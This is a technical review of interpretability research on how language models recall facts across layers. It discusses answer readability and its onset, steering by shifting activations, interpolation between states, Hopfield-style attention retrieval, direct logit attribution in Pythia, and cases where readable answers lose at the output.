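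The answer to a test question is readable if the nearest centroid, among answers of the same kind, belongs to the answer the model gave. In a handful of the residual stream's dimensions, the values are so large that they would swamp all the others when distances are measured. Rana therefore keeps the 128 directions in which the states vary most and rescales them to equal variance, a step called whitening. Readability is the share of test questions with a readable answer:

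| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 28 | 42 | 16 |
| Questions answered correctly | 63% | 58% | 67% | 48% |
| Onset layer | 15 | 20 | 26 | 10 |
| Onset as a share of depth | 47% | 71% | 62% | 62% |
| Readability one layer earlier | 32% | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| Readability at the onset layer | 71% | 67% | 83% | 74% |
| Highest readability | 94% | 92% | 92% | 86% |

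As noted earlier, averaging over questions can't explain the 39-point jump in Llama 3.1 8B, but a threshold might.

### How much the threshold exaggerates

A state slightly nearer to Argentina's centroid than to Chile's gets the same readability score as one exactly on Argentina's centroid. Even so, if the states had been steadily approaching the boundary between two answers, readability should have started to rise before the onset. Rana found that readability was already between 20 and 55 per cent by the onset, depending on the model and layer, and had not been rising before the jump.

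A rough calculation shows how large the movement has to be. Suppose that there are 24 possible answers, that their centroids are all the same distance apart, and that states scatter around their own centroid in a bell curve, equally in every direction. Readability then depends only on the distance between two centroids divided by the standard deviation of the scatter:

| Distance divided by scatter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
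|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 4% | 14% | 32% | 57% | 79% | 92% |

A rise from 32 to 71 per cent requires the ratio to increase from 2.0 to about 3.6, and the peak of 94 per cent corresponds to a ratio of about 5.2. One layer would therefore account for about half of the ratio's increase from the plateau to the peak. If the ratio had risen evenly from 0 to 5.2 over 32 layers, no layer would have added more than about 4 percentage points. Real states don't scatter this neatly, and Rana's questions have between 10 and 24 candidate answers, but the difference between 4 points and 39 is too large for the threshold alone to explain.

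### Tightness rises more slowly

Rana also measured the same states without a threshold and without whitening. Tightness compares how far apart the centroids are with how widely the questions scatter around them:

$$T = \frac{B}{S}$$

$$B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|c_k - m|^2, \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}|h_n - r_n|^2$$

The $K$ centroids $c_k$ belong to answers of one kind, and $m$ is the average of these centroids. For the $n$-th of $N$ test questions, $h_n$ is the state and $r_n$ is the centroid of the answer that the model gave. If every state moved a little closer to its centroid, tightness would rise a little, no matter how many states crossed a boundary.

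Tightness rose 16- to 25-fold from its lowest value to its highest. The two steps around the onset account for the 16 to 32 per cent of this rise noted earlier, so together they multiplied tightness by between 1.6 and 2.8. The rough calculation above implies that a single layer multiplied the corresponding ratio by a little over three (3.6²/2.0²). The two measures needn't agree, because whitening changes how much each direction counts, but tightness, the continuous measure, shows the less abrupt change.

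The logarithmic scale suits the comparison. Rana cites earlier work on trained classifiers in which the classes separated by a roughly constant factor per layer, which would produce a straight line on this scale. The language models instead speed up at the onset. On a linear scale, the later layers would count for more and the onset would probably look less important.

But the rise in tightness over the ten or so layers after the onset doesn't have to come from continued recall. Tightness also increases when the scatter shrinks, and much of the scatter may come from things like the wording of the question or the identity of the subject. If later layers removed that information while leaving "Argentina" as it was, tightness would still rise. The step account is therefore consistent with ten layers of slow convergence, provided that the step means the arrival of the answer and not every change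 in the state.

Sports were the exception, with readability jumping by only 7 to 19 percentage points, compared with 41 to 52 for countries, cities and languages. Sports are the only answers in the set that aren't names, but they also come from a single type of question and have the fewest candidates. Rana can't tell which of these differences matters. Google DeepMind's evidence for a lookup spread over several layers in Pythia also came from athletes' sports. That study looked at the subject position and Rana's at the final position, but the fact that both results involve sports is a reason not to generalise from sports to languages, or the reverse.

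### What the centroids represent

If the centroids captured only the form of a question, the jump would be weak evidence about recall. Rana built Llama 3.1 8B's centroids from one type of question and tested them on others. Readability at 90 per cent of the model's depth was 91 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for ordinary centroids. A country's centroid learned from questions about people's citizenship therefore also identifies that country in questions about towns and films. Centroids built only from plain questions worked equally well on the rewordings.

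Alternatively, a centroid might be only the direction that raises the logit of the answer's name. To check, Rana removed each state's component along the output vectors for the tokens of all 62 names, rebuilt the centroids, and again got 94 per cent. This rules out the simplest version of the objection. But a state might encode the word "Argentina" in a form that the output matrix can't yet decode, and Rana acknowledges that the experiment can't distinguish this from information about the country.

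Even when an answer appears suddenly, the state at the onset layer may lie between several answers. Some wrong answers were near misses, meaning the model chose the right option when Rana turned the question into multiple choice. For these, the right answer's centroid had a median rank of 1 or 2 (depending on the model) in closeness to the state at that layer, compared with 4 to 8 for other wrong answers.

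### Moving a state from one answer to another

Being able to read an answer from a state doesn't show that the model uses it. Rana therefore took questions that a model had answered wrongly (121 to 233 per model) and shifted the final state from the wrong answer's centroid towards the right one's:

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}})$$

Before the onset, shifts towards the right answer's centroid corrected 0 to 1 per cent of the answers. At 90 per cent of depth, they corrected 97 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, 94 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B and 83 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. Random shifts of the same length changed the answer in 14 to 34 per cent of cases but made it right in only 2 to 4 per cent. Shifts towards a third answer's centroid produced that answer 82 to 95 per cent of the time at this depth, so the method doesn't depend on the target being true.

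The centroids move apart with depth, so later shifts are much larger. The shifts were 3–5 per cent of the state's length at 20 per cent of depth and 42–49 per cent at 90 per cent of depth. Rana therefore compared shifts of similar size on either side of the onset. Just before the onset, a full shift (5–8 per cent of the state's length) corrected at most 1 per cent of wrong answers. At the first depth tested at or after the onset, half a shift (6–8 per cent of the state's length) corrected 4–16 per cent.

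In Llama 3.2 1B, Rana also enlarged the early shifts:

| Layer and size of shift | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| Before the onset, 17% of the state's length | at most 2% |
| Before the onset, 44% of the state's length | at most 4% |
| Before the onset, 44% in a random direction | 4% |
| Onset layer, 17% of the state's length | 36% |

The large early shifts changed up to 28 per cent of the model's replies, but almost never to the right answer. About a third of the answers could be decoded just before the onset, although they didn't determine the model's reply at that point. Rana suggests that attention brings in the real answer at the onset, and that this answer overwhelms whatever the experimenter added earlier, but hasn't tested this.

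These results support the view that the state's function changes at the onset, as well as its position. They don't establish that the change happens within one layer, because Rana shifted states at only seven depths. In Llama 3.1 8B, the tested layers nearest the onset were 11 and 16. After the onset, later shifts also worked more often, so the state's control over the answer kept growing. Some of that growth may occur because the late shifts are large and close enough to the output to write in the answer directly.

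### Mixing two states

A direct test for a switch uses the mixture introduced earlier, in which $\alpha$ goes from 0 (one state) to 1 (the other). The experimenter puts each mixture into the network, runs the remaining layers and measures the output on a continuous scale, then checks whether this measure changes evenly with $\alpha$ or stays flat and then changes suddenly.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, did this with Qwen2 and OLMo models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They mixed the states $A$ and $B$ of two prompts after the first layer, at the last position, and put the mixture into the run on the first prompt. Writing $F$ for the rest of the network, they measured how far the last layer's state moved:

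$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A))\rVert$$

They divided this by $d(1)$, so an even response gives a straight line with a slope of 1. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in". The curve for this pair in Qwen2 0.5B was flat at both ends with a sharp jump in between. The difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve, so the jump wasn't specific to the distance measure. Pairs that ended in words of similar meaning, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines.

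Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. To see how common these regions are, they took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books and tested 50 values of $\alpha$ for each pair. The median curve was steeper in larger models. Models with random weights gave almost straight lines, and the curves became steeper during training, so the switching comes from training rather than from the architecture. Mixing after layer 7 of Qwen2 1.5B instead of layer 1 gave smoother curves that still had a clear jump.

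For factual recall, it matters a great deal at which position the states are mixed. In Qwen2 0.5B, the pairs whose steepest slope was below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, while those with slopes above 10 ended in different ones. After one layer, the state at the last position probably still consists largely of the token there, so the experiment mostly tests whether the network switches between reading one word and another. The Merkel and Gates prompts both end in "is", so we would learn almost nothing about "German" and "English" from mixing their last-position states after layer 1.

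### A sharp switch made by many layers

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, found that the abrupt response in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, builds up over many layers rather than arising in one. They mixed states early in the network and measured the response after each later layer. The flat parts became flatter and the jump steeper layer by layer. The steepness depended mainly on how many layers lay between the mixing and the measurement, although earlier layers contributed somewhat more than later ones.

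A simple function shows how this can happen. Suppose that each layer turns a mixture $\alpha$ into $3\alpha^2 - 2\alpha^3$, which leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are and pulls everything else gently towards the nearer end. Two mixtures that start fairly close together then separate like this:

| Layers passed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
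| Starting at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Each layer multiplies the slope at the midpoint by 1.5, so five layers give a slope of 7.6 and ten give nearly 58. The network as a whole behaves like a switch even though no single layer does, so a steep curve in a mixing experiment is compatible with the gradual account.

Shinkle and Heimersheim also tested which sublayers were responsible for the switching. They fixed the attention outputs at their average over all the mixtures, so that these no longer varied with $\alpha$, and the curves hardly changed. When they did the same to the MLP outputs, the flat regions disappeared. In this model, then, the MLPs together produce the switching.

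In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that natural states resist small disturbances in six newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Janiak and colleagues had mentioned Gemma as an exception, without giving details. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned states from short pieces of web text towards directions that represent a concept, such as the average difference between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They compared single concepts with mixtures of two, and in Gemma 2 9B the mixtures had to be slightly stronger to have the same effect.

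An exponent $p$ describes how effective a mixture of concepts is compared with a single concept. It is 2 if they are equally effective and higher if the mixture is less effective. For two equally potent concepts, an even mixture has to be $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as strong as either concept alone to have the same effect. The average $p$ for concept directions was 2.42, so an even mixture has to be about 6 per cent stronger. Random directions and other controls gave values within 0.05 of 2. The network therefore responds differently to single concepts and mixtures, but the difference is small.

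One explanation is that the network corrects errors by ignoring small disturbances while still responding to real concepts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider the possibility that the network pulls any unfamiliar state back towards familiar ones. This would complicate a test of recall, because a state halfway between Merkel and Gates corresponds to no real person. A flat stretch might show the network correcting an unfamiliar state rather than keeping the same answer.

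### Mixing states on factual prompts

The experiments closest to factual recall leave this question open. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) mixes states from factually correct responses with the average state of hallucinated ones, then measures the result with a logistic classifier, a simple model that separates the two kinds of state. If the classifier is applied directly to the mixed state, its log-odds change linearly with the mixing weight $\alpha$, and converting them to a probability gives an S-shaped curve. That shape would then come from the classifier and would not show how the language model responds.

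*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) mixes a model's states from two prompts that ask for the same fact, such as the capital of Canada, in different languages. For most models, accuracy on the mixtures was between the accuracies in the two languages. This suggests that mixing two states doesn't necessarily destroy the fact they share, which is reassuring about the method. But the result can't show a switch between answers, because both prompts have the same answer.

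An experimenter could test this on the Merkel prompt by mixing the states at "Merkel" and "Gates" after each layer, across all the tokens of the names, and recording the margin between "German" and "English" for each value of $\alpha$. As a control, they would also mix Merkel with another German speaker. If "German" became much weaker halfway between the two German speakers, part of any change in the first experiment would come from the mixed state being unusual. If "German" stayed strong, a margin that stayed flat and then suddenly reversed between Merkel and Gates would be good evidence that the network switches between the two languages.

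Repeating the test at several layers would help show where the switching happens. In the lowest layers, a sharp reversal might mean only that the network is identifying which name it has read. If the curve were still sharp when the experimenter mixed final states that already contained the answer, the network would be switching abruptly between answers it had already recalled. Rana's centroids could serve as the endpoints for this later test, with the shift divided into 50 small steps instead of one.

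### How attention can switch

MLPs may produce the switching in GPT-2 Large, but attention could do so too, because softmax makes positions compete. Suppose that a head at "is" scores ten positions. Nine get the same score, and the target, "Merkel", scores higher by $g$. Dividing the exponential of the target's score by the sum for all ten positions gives its weight:

$$w = \frac{e^g}{e^g + 9}$$

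| Score advantage $g$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the target | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Equal increases in the advantage raise the weight by very different amounts. The first two units add 0.35, the next two add 0.41, and the last two add only 0.12. The curve also flattens when the advantage is negative, because the weight can't fall below zero.

How sudden the change looks depends on how far the score moves. The weight rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the advantage grows by about 4.4 units, whatever the number of distractors. If mixing two states moves $g$ through 6 units, this rise takes up most of the range of $\alpha$. If mixing moves $g$ through 44 units and the crossing is well inside the range of $\alpha$, the rise takes up a tenth of that range and looks like a switch.

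The same arithmetic can turn slow preparation into a quick arrival across layers. Suppose that the state at "is" improves as a query for "Merkel", raising $g$ by one unit per layer, and that similar heads in successive layers use it as their query. If the advantage started out strongly negative, the target's weight would stay near zero for many layers. It would then rise from 0.10 to 0.86 in four layers. In the dictionary task that Zeng and colleagues studied, removing three preparatory layers cut the attention on the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06. For a single head, that would correspond to losing about 4.3 units of score advantage.

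### One-step retrieval in a Hopfield network

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, connected this competition to an older theory of memory. A Hopfield network stores a set of patterns and, starting from an incomplete or noisy one, moves towards the stored pattern it most resembles. In their modern version, the patterns are vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, which form the columns of a matrix $X$. The network updates its current state $\xi$ by

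$$\xi_{\text{new}} = X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^{T}\xi)$$

This update compares the state with every pattern, turns the similarities into weights and returns the weighted average of the patterns. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the best match dominates the average. Attention performs the same operation, with the query as the state and the keys as the patterns, and then applies another matrix to produce its output. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) specifies that attention is exactly equivalent to this update when there is one head and its projection matrices leave their inputs unchanged.

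Whether one update is enough depends on how distinct the patterns are. Ramsauer and colleagues define the separation of pattern $i$ as its similarity to itself minus its greatest similarity to any other pattern:

$$\Delta_i = x_i^{T}x_i - \max_{j \ne i} x_i^{T}x_j$$

Take the simplest case, in which the state already equals $x_i$. Every other pattern then scores at least $\beta\Delta_i$ lower, so the $N-1$ others together receive at most $(N-1)e^{-\beta\Delta_i}$ of the weight. If no vector is longer than $M$, replacing $x_i$ entirely with another pattern would move the result by at most $2M$. The error after one update is therefore at most

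$$2M(N-1)\,e^{-\beta\Delta_i}$$

With ten patterns and $\beta\Delta_i = 6$, this is less than 5 per cent of $M$. The full theorem covers states that are only near $x_i$, by reducing the separation to allow for their distance from $x_i$. The error shrinks exponentially as the separation grows, so a single update can retrieve a well-separated pattern almost perfectly.

When several patterns resemble one another, the update returns a blend of them, and repeating the update may settle on that blend, which Ramsauer and colleagues call a metastable state. If no pattern stands out, the result is close to the average of all the stored patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues counted how many positions made up 90 per cent of the attention weight in BERT, an early transformer, and found that most heads were blending. In the lower layers, many heads averaged over a very large number of positions. Attention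 can therefore retrieve a pattern in one step under the right conditions, but most of BERT's heads do not work this way.

The theory also applies less to stored facts than its vocabulary suggests. In ordinary attention, the patterns come from the prompt. The theorem could explain how a head at "is" picks out "Merkel" from the other positions in a single layer, but the link between Merkel and German has to come from the weights.

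An MLP resembles the update formula. Its first matrix compares the state with a set of stored vectors, and its second returns a weighted sum of another set. Ramsauer and colleagues describe a layer of this kind with learned patterns, which could replace an ordinary fully connected layer. But their layer uses softmax, whereas the MLPs considered here compute each neuron's activation independently. A single pattern therefore doesn't have to dominate, and the proof of one-step retrieval doesn't carry over. A trained MLP could still retrieve a fact in one layer if only the neurons for that fact were active. This has to be tested empirically, and in Pythia the lookup of athletes' sports involved several interdependent MLPs.

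Stacking layers doesn't restore the guarantee either, because a transformer applies different weights in each layer. Repeated Hopfield updates steadily lower a quantity called the energy, which stops the network from wandering between patterns. *Part 1: Do Metastable Token Clusters exist in Trained Transformers?* tests a related theory of attention, in which a similar quantity should only rise. In GPT-2, BERT and ALBERT models, the states at different positions formed clusters that persisted over several layers, as the theory predicts. But the quantity fell at some point in every model and for every prompt, so the steady attraction that the theory assumes isn't what holds the clusters together.

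## Adding up the contributions and the final choice between answers

Mixing two states treats everything above the mixing layer as a single block. Direct logit attribution instead divides the final score of "German" among the individual heads and MLPs, which is possible because the state at the final position is a sum. It estimates how strongly each component supports the answer. It does the same for competing tokens, which can win even when the right answer has considerable support.

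### Splitting a logit into contributions

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding up the products. Suppose for now that the final normalisation only divides the state by its size, $\sigma$. The logit of token $v$ is then

$$z_v = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(W_U[v]\cdot h^{0} + \sum_{l}\sum_{k} W_U[v]\cdot a^{l,k} + \sum_{l} W_U[v]\cdot m^{l}\right)$$

where $W_U[v]$ is the row of the output matrix for that token, $a^{l,k}$ is what head $k$ in layer $l$ adds at the final position, and $m^{l}$ is what the MLP adds there. Each term is one component's contribution. Researchers usually subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary, because raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

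Normalisation makes these attributions inexact, because $\sigma$ depends on all the components together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head contributes 30 to "German" before the division, everything else contributes 70, and $\sigma$ is 10. The logit is 10, and the method attributes 3 of it to the head. But if removing the head reduces $\sigma$ to 9, the logit becomes 70/9, or about 7.8, so removing the head lowers the logit by only about 2.2. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 Small, the attributions differed from the measured direct effects of heads by about half on average, but were exact in a version of the model without this normalisation.

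The method also measures only direct contributions. It assigns no contribution to the MLPs at "Merkel", however much they recalled, because they write to a different position and affect "is" only through attention. If a later head erases something an earlier one wrote, both appear to make large contributions, with opposite signs, even though removing both would change the output little.

### Four mechanisms in Pythia

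Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, applied this method to Pythia 2.8B. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and kept only those with the right answer among the ten highest-scoring tokens. A head's output is itself a weighted sum over positions, so they could also measure the subject's and the relation's contributions to each head separately. They called a head a subject head if the subject's tokens contributed more than ten times as much as the relation's, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise.

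| Component | Source of its contribution | What it raises | Share of the answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "Colosseum" | Properties of the subject, such as Italy and Rome | 18% |
| Relation heads | "country of" | Countries in general | 24% |
| Mixed heads | Both | Italy, along with other countries and properties | 27% |
| MLPs | The final position | Countries in general | 30% |

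The shares are for the whole dataset and leave out several components that lower the answer's score.

Subject heads add much the same properties regardless of the question. One of them still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads mostly ignore the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the five most important relation heads for sports with outputs from a prompt about a different athlete, the model did no worse on average.

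None of these groups has to single out the right answer. In an invented example, subject heads add 3 to "Italy" and 3 to "Rome", while relation heads add 2 to "Italy" and 2 to "France". "Italy" wins with 5, against 3 for "Rome" and 2 for "France", although each group supports another token just as strongly. Spread over five layers, the contributions might add up like this:

| After layer | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
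|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of head in this layer | Subject | Subject | Relation | Subject | Relation |
| Italy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rome | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| France | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Top answer | Rome | Rome | tie | Italy | Italy |

As in the earlier example of an even rise, "Italy" gains the same amount in every layer but takes the lead in only one, here layer 19. The order of the heads determines which layer that is. If both relation heads came first, followed by the head that adds 1 to "Italy" and 2 to "Rome", "Italy" would take the lead at that third head, which is also the head that adds the most to "Rome".

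Pythia's real output for the Colosseum looks similar, with "Italy" ranked first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. One mixed head in layer 26 added 1.21 to "Rome" and 1.07 to "Italy", while another in layer 23 added 0.94 to "Rome" and 1.26 to "Italy".

Which components seem to matter depends on the wrong answer used for comparison. In the invented example, the relation heads supply all of the 2-point lead "Italy" has over "Rome", and the subject heads supply all of its 3-point lead over "France". Chughtai and colleagues removed each group's direct contribution in Pythia and found that the relation heads mattered most for questions about a building's country. The intact model's loss on these questions corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 60 per cent for the right answer. This fell to about 2 per cent without the relation heads, compared with 17 per cent without the subject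 heads, 9 without the mixed heads and 21 without the MLPs. The balance was different for other relations. Removing the subject heads raised the loss by only 17 per cent for sports, and removing the relation heads raised it by only 11 per cent for the main nutrient in a food.

These results favour the gradual account of how the answer builds up at the final position, because the heads that the researchers describe range from layer 13 to layer 26. Having several mechanisms wouldn't be enough to support that account, since they could all sit in one layer. The results don't show how the subject's state came to contain "Italy". They also come mainly from one model and from categorical answers such as countries and sports. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, some relation heads did favour the right sport, because information about the athlete had already reached the positions they read from. Chughtai and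 colleagues expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits.

### Last layers that lower the right answer

Some contributions to the right answer are negative, and the largest may come at the end. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tested five models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 7B on countries' capitals and the developers of products. They applied the logit lens to the final position after each layer.

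In GPT-2 Small, whose 12 layers are numbered 0 to 11, the country's name appeared at the final position after layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. The MLP in layer 10 caused the switch. Read on its own through the lens, this MLP's output gave both the country and the capital a probability of zero. But part of the output pointed from the country towards the capital, so adding the whole output to the state put the capital ahead. To isolate that part, the researchers approximated the MLP's output as a reweighted sum of the head outputs plus a fixed vector. Within the plane defined by the two tokens' output vectors, the fixed vector had a cosine of 0.946 with the direction from country to capital, where 1 would be perfect alignment.

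This seems to be a lookup in a single layer at the final position, though the cosine makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A random direction in a plane would come that close about one time in ten. A head in layer 9 could also turn some countries into their capitals by itself, which Lv and colleagues describe as a partial lookup. In GPT-2 Large, the capital moved slightly ahead of the country at layer 22, but the two stayed nearly level until layer 27, which the researchers chose as the layer of the lookup. Using the first crossing instead would have placed the lookup five layers earlier.

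The probability of the capital then fell sharply in the last layers. Lv and colleagues found two causes in the final layer. Most of its heads attended to the first token of the prompt, and some wrote common tokens such as "and" and "a" into the final state. The final MLP also moved the state away from the capital and towards an average of all tokens, weighted by their frequency. In GPT-2 Small, restricting the heads and subtracting the MLP's fixed vector raised the capital's final probability from 5.53 to 25.93 per cent.

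The researchers call this a mechanism against overconfidence, because training heavily penalizes a model for being confident and wrong. They could check the explanation for the final MLP only in the GPT-2 family, and they describe it as anecdotal, but removing the suppression also raised the answer's probability in other models. The answer's probability fell less when the prompt began with one or two worked examples. Without examples, GPT-2 Small tends to continue "The capital of France is" with a word like "not", so part of the fall may reflect uncertainty about what kind of word comes next.

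This fall fits neither a steady rise nor a single step after which the answer stays in place. Undoing the last layer's changes brings much of the probability back, so the fall doesn't mean that the model has lost the fact. But it complicates measures of sharpness that treat the final value as the end of the rise. If the probability of "Paris" jumped to 30 per cent in one layer and ended at 6 per cent, that layer would account for 500 per cent of the rise. Measuring the rise up to the peak and reporting the fall separately would avoid this problem. Tracking rank instead of probability would hide the fall, and Lv and colleagues point out that earlier research missed it for this reason.

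### Readable answers that lose

The right answer can also end up scoring lower than another answer. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked how often this happens when the right answer was readable earlier in the network. They tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions each from PopQA, a dataset of facts. They put three worked examples before each question so that the model would begin directly with an answer. The models answered only 14 to 28 per cent of the questions correctly.

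The researchers distinguish whether an answer is readable from whether it is written, and test both on the answer's first token. The answer is written if this token has a positive selection margin at the output, counting only tokens that contain a letter or a digit. It is readable if the token's best score in the layers between 40 and 90 per cent of depth exceeds the best score of every decoy. The decoys are the first tokens of up to eight answers to other questions of the same type.

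They read the states in three ways: with the logit lens, with a translator like the tuned lens, and with a probe trained to pick out right answers from decoys. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe with a randomly chosen candidate marked as correct. The table gives the percentage of failures in which the right answer was readable:

| Model | Failures out of 500 | Logit lens | Translator | Probe | Random control |
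|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 358 | 36.0 | 42.5 | 30.2 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 423 | 27.2 | 38.5 | 28.1 | 13.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 383 | 41.8 | 41.5 | 27.2 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 399 | 37.3 | 39.3 | 27.8 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 409 | 23.2 | 33.3 | 30.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 426 | 25.6 | 37.8 | 30.3 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 403 | 25.8 | 40.2 | 29.3 | 14.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 369 | 38.5 | 41.7 | 30.6 | 10.0 |

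By chance, the right answer would rank above all eight decoys 11 per cent of the time, and the control result was close to this. All three readers do clearly better, but their results often differ on individual questions, and only 10 to 16 per cent of failures were readable by all three.

However, "readable" is a weak condition here. Suppose someone was born in Hamburg and the model answers "Berlin". If the state at a middle layer merely favoured German cities, "Hamburg" could score higher than eight decoys such as "Lima" and "Tokyo" without the model having retrieved the birthplace. In some of these failures, the model may therefore have had only partial information that never narrowed to one answer. A stricter test would use decoys that fit all the other information the model encodes about the subject.

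These results are best taken from the current version of the paper, because an earlier version normalised the final state twice by mistake. The scores computed from that state gave the same top token as the model in only 16 to 88 per cent of test cases, compared with 96 to 100 per cent after the correction. Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn their conclusion that models divide into two types, one limited by weak support for the right answer and the other by strong competing answers.

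### Giving the answer its usual support

To find out how much support the right answer lacked, Ruscio and Thompson changed the final state directly. Let $h$ be that state after normalisation and $u$ a vector of length 1 in the direction of the answer's row in the output matrix. The answer's support is $\pi = h \cdot u$, and its logit is $\pi$ times the length of the row. The researchers replaced $\pi$ with $T$, the median support for right answers among the model's own successes:

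$$h' = h + (T - \pi)\,u$$

This put the right token first in 83 to 92 per cent of failures, compared with less than 1 per cent for random changes of the same size. Changing the original winner's support to the usual level for a losing competitor did so in only 3 to 8 per cent.

The edit doesn't show that the model had stored the answer, because the experimenter supplies it. The same method would presumably also put many wrong cities first. When the researchers paired failures that had similar margins but differed in whether the answer had been readable, the edit worked less often for the readable ones in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. They treat this comparison as provisional because of how they matched their records, but they found the same tendency in five Qwen3 models for which they had better records.

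The cases that the edit can't repair are more informative. Suppose right answers typically reach a logit of 16 when the model succeeds. An answer raised to 16 wins if its strongest competitor has 14 and loses if the competitor has 17. In a real model, the edit also moves the competitor a little, because the two directions overlap. The wrong answer would still win in 7 to 16 per cent of failures in the eight models, and in 51 per cent in Qwen3 0.6B. Ruscio and Thompson could calculate which failures would remain before they made the edit. None of the answers they expected to fail recovered, which follows from the arithmetic.

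Common tokens seem to get higher scores whatever the question. The average of the final states over all the questions already gave the wrong winner a higher score than the right answer in 67 to 82 per cent of failures, and scores from this average state correlated with how common each token is. But removing the direction linked to frequency recovered the right answer in at most about 5 per cent of failures, so a bias towards common tokens explains few of the failures by itself.

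When the researchers made the edit during generation, the first token was right in 83 to 93 per cent of failures, but the full answer was right in only 31 to 38 per cent. In each model, fewer than half of the answers that began correctly were correct in full. If the model had recalled the whole answer and merely failed to select its first token, it should usually have completed the answer once that token was supplied, especially since Gupta and colleagues found that later tokens need fewer layers than the first. The low rate suggests that in many of these failures the model had not recalled the fact at all.

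### Wordings that succeed and fail

Comparing a success and a failure on the same fact avoids the problem of supplying the answer from outside. Ruscio and Thompson looked for questions that a model answered correctly in one format, such as "Question" and "Answer", but wrongly in another, such as "Q" and "A". They found 18 to 45 such pairs per model. They then moved states or outputs at the final position from the successful prompt into the failing one:

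| What they moved | Recovery, same question (%) | Recovery, different question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| State entering the last quarter of the layers | 56–89 | 0–12 |
| MLP outputs in the last quarter | 50–90 | 0–10 |
| Attention outputs in the last quarter | 24–64 | 0–36 |

The state entering the last quarter of the layers usually contains enough to produce the right answer, so the difference between success and failure often arises earlier. Replacing all the attention and MLP outputs in an equal number of middle layers recovered 39 to 74 per cent of the answers, and replacing those in early layers recovered 21 to 45 per cent. No single part of the network therefore accounts for the whole difference.

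But these percentages don't measure how much each part contributes. Questions that flip from right to wrong after a small format change probably have margins close to zero, so even a small part of the support may reverse the answer.

### Whether selection is part of retrieval

One meaning of retrieval that Hochman and colleagues distinguish is the point at which a representation has become rich enough to elicit the right answer. The readable failures and the competitors that survive the edit both suggest that this point depends on more than how well the state supports the answer. Suppose the logit of "German" starts at 0 and rises by 1 in each of 32 layers. It overtakes a competitor that stays at 9.5 at layer 10 and one that stays at 19.5 at layer 20, but it never overtakes one that stays at 40. By this definition, the model retrieves "German" at different layers, or not at all, even though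 support for "German" grows the same way in each case.

The step account could still hold if this concerns selection, which happens after retrieval. The state might acquire "German" in one layer, and a separate, later process might then favor "English". Ruscio and Thompson also describe their subject as a later stage than the storage of a fact. This explanation is reasonable when the model has recalled the whole answer, but the poor completions suggest that many failures aren't of this kind.

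Retrieval and selection also overlap across layers. In Pythia 2.8B, Chughtai and colleagues found subject heads in layers 17 and 21 and a relation head between them, in layer 18. The network was therefore still retrieving facts about the subject after it had begun to favour one type of answer. Retrieval and selection could still be two processes, but there is no layer where one ends and the other begins.

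Which experiments count as evidence depends on what "retrieval" means. If it means that the answer is present in the state, tests that wait for the model to output the answer can place retrieval at too late a layer, because the answer must also beat its competitors. Lenses and probes are more relevant here, provided that the decoys are hard enough. If retrieval means that the state elicits the answer, output tests measure the right thing, but the layer they identify depends on the whole prompt. A rewording that strengthened "English" could then delay the retrieval of "German" without weakening the support for "German". To distinguish a stronger competitor from weaker support for the answer, researchers should plot the logits of the answer and its strongest competitor separately, along with the margin between them.
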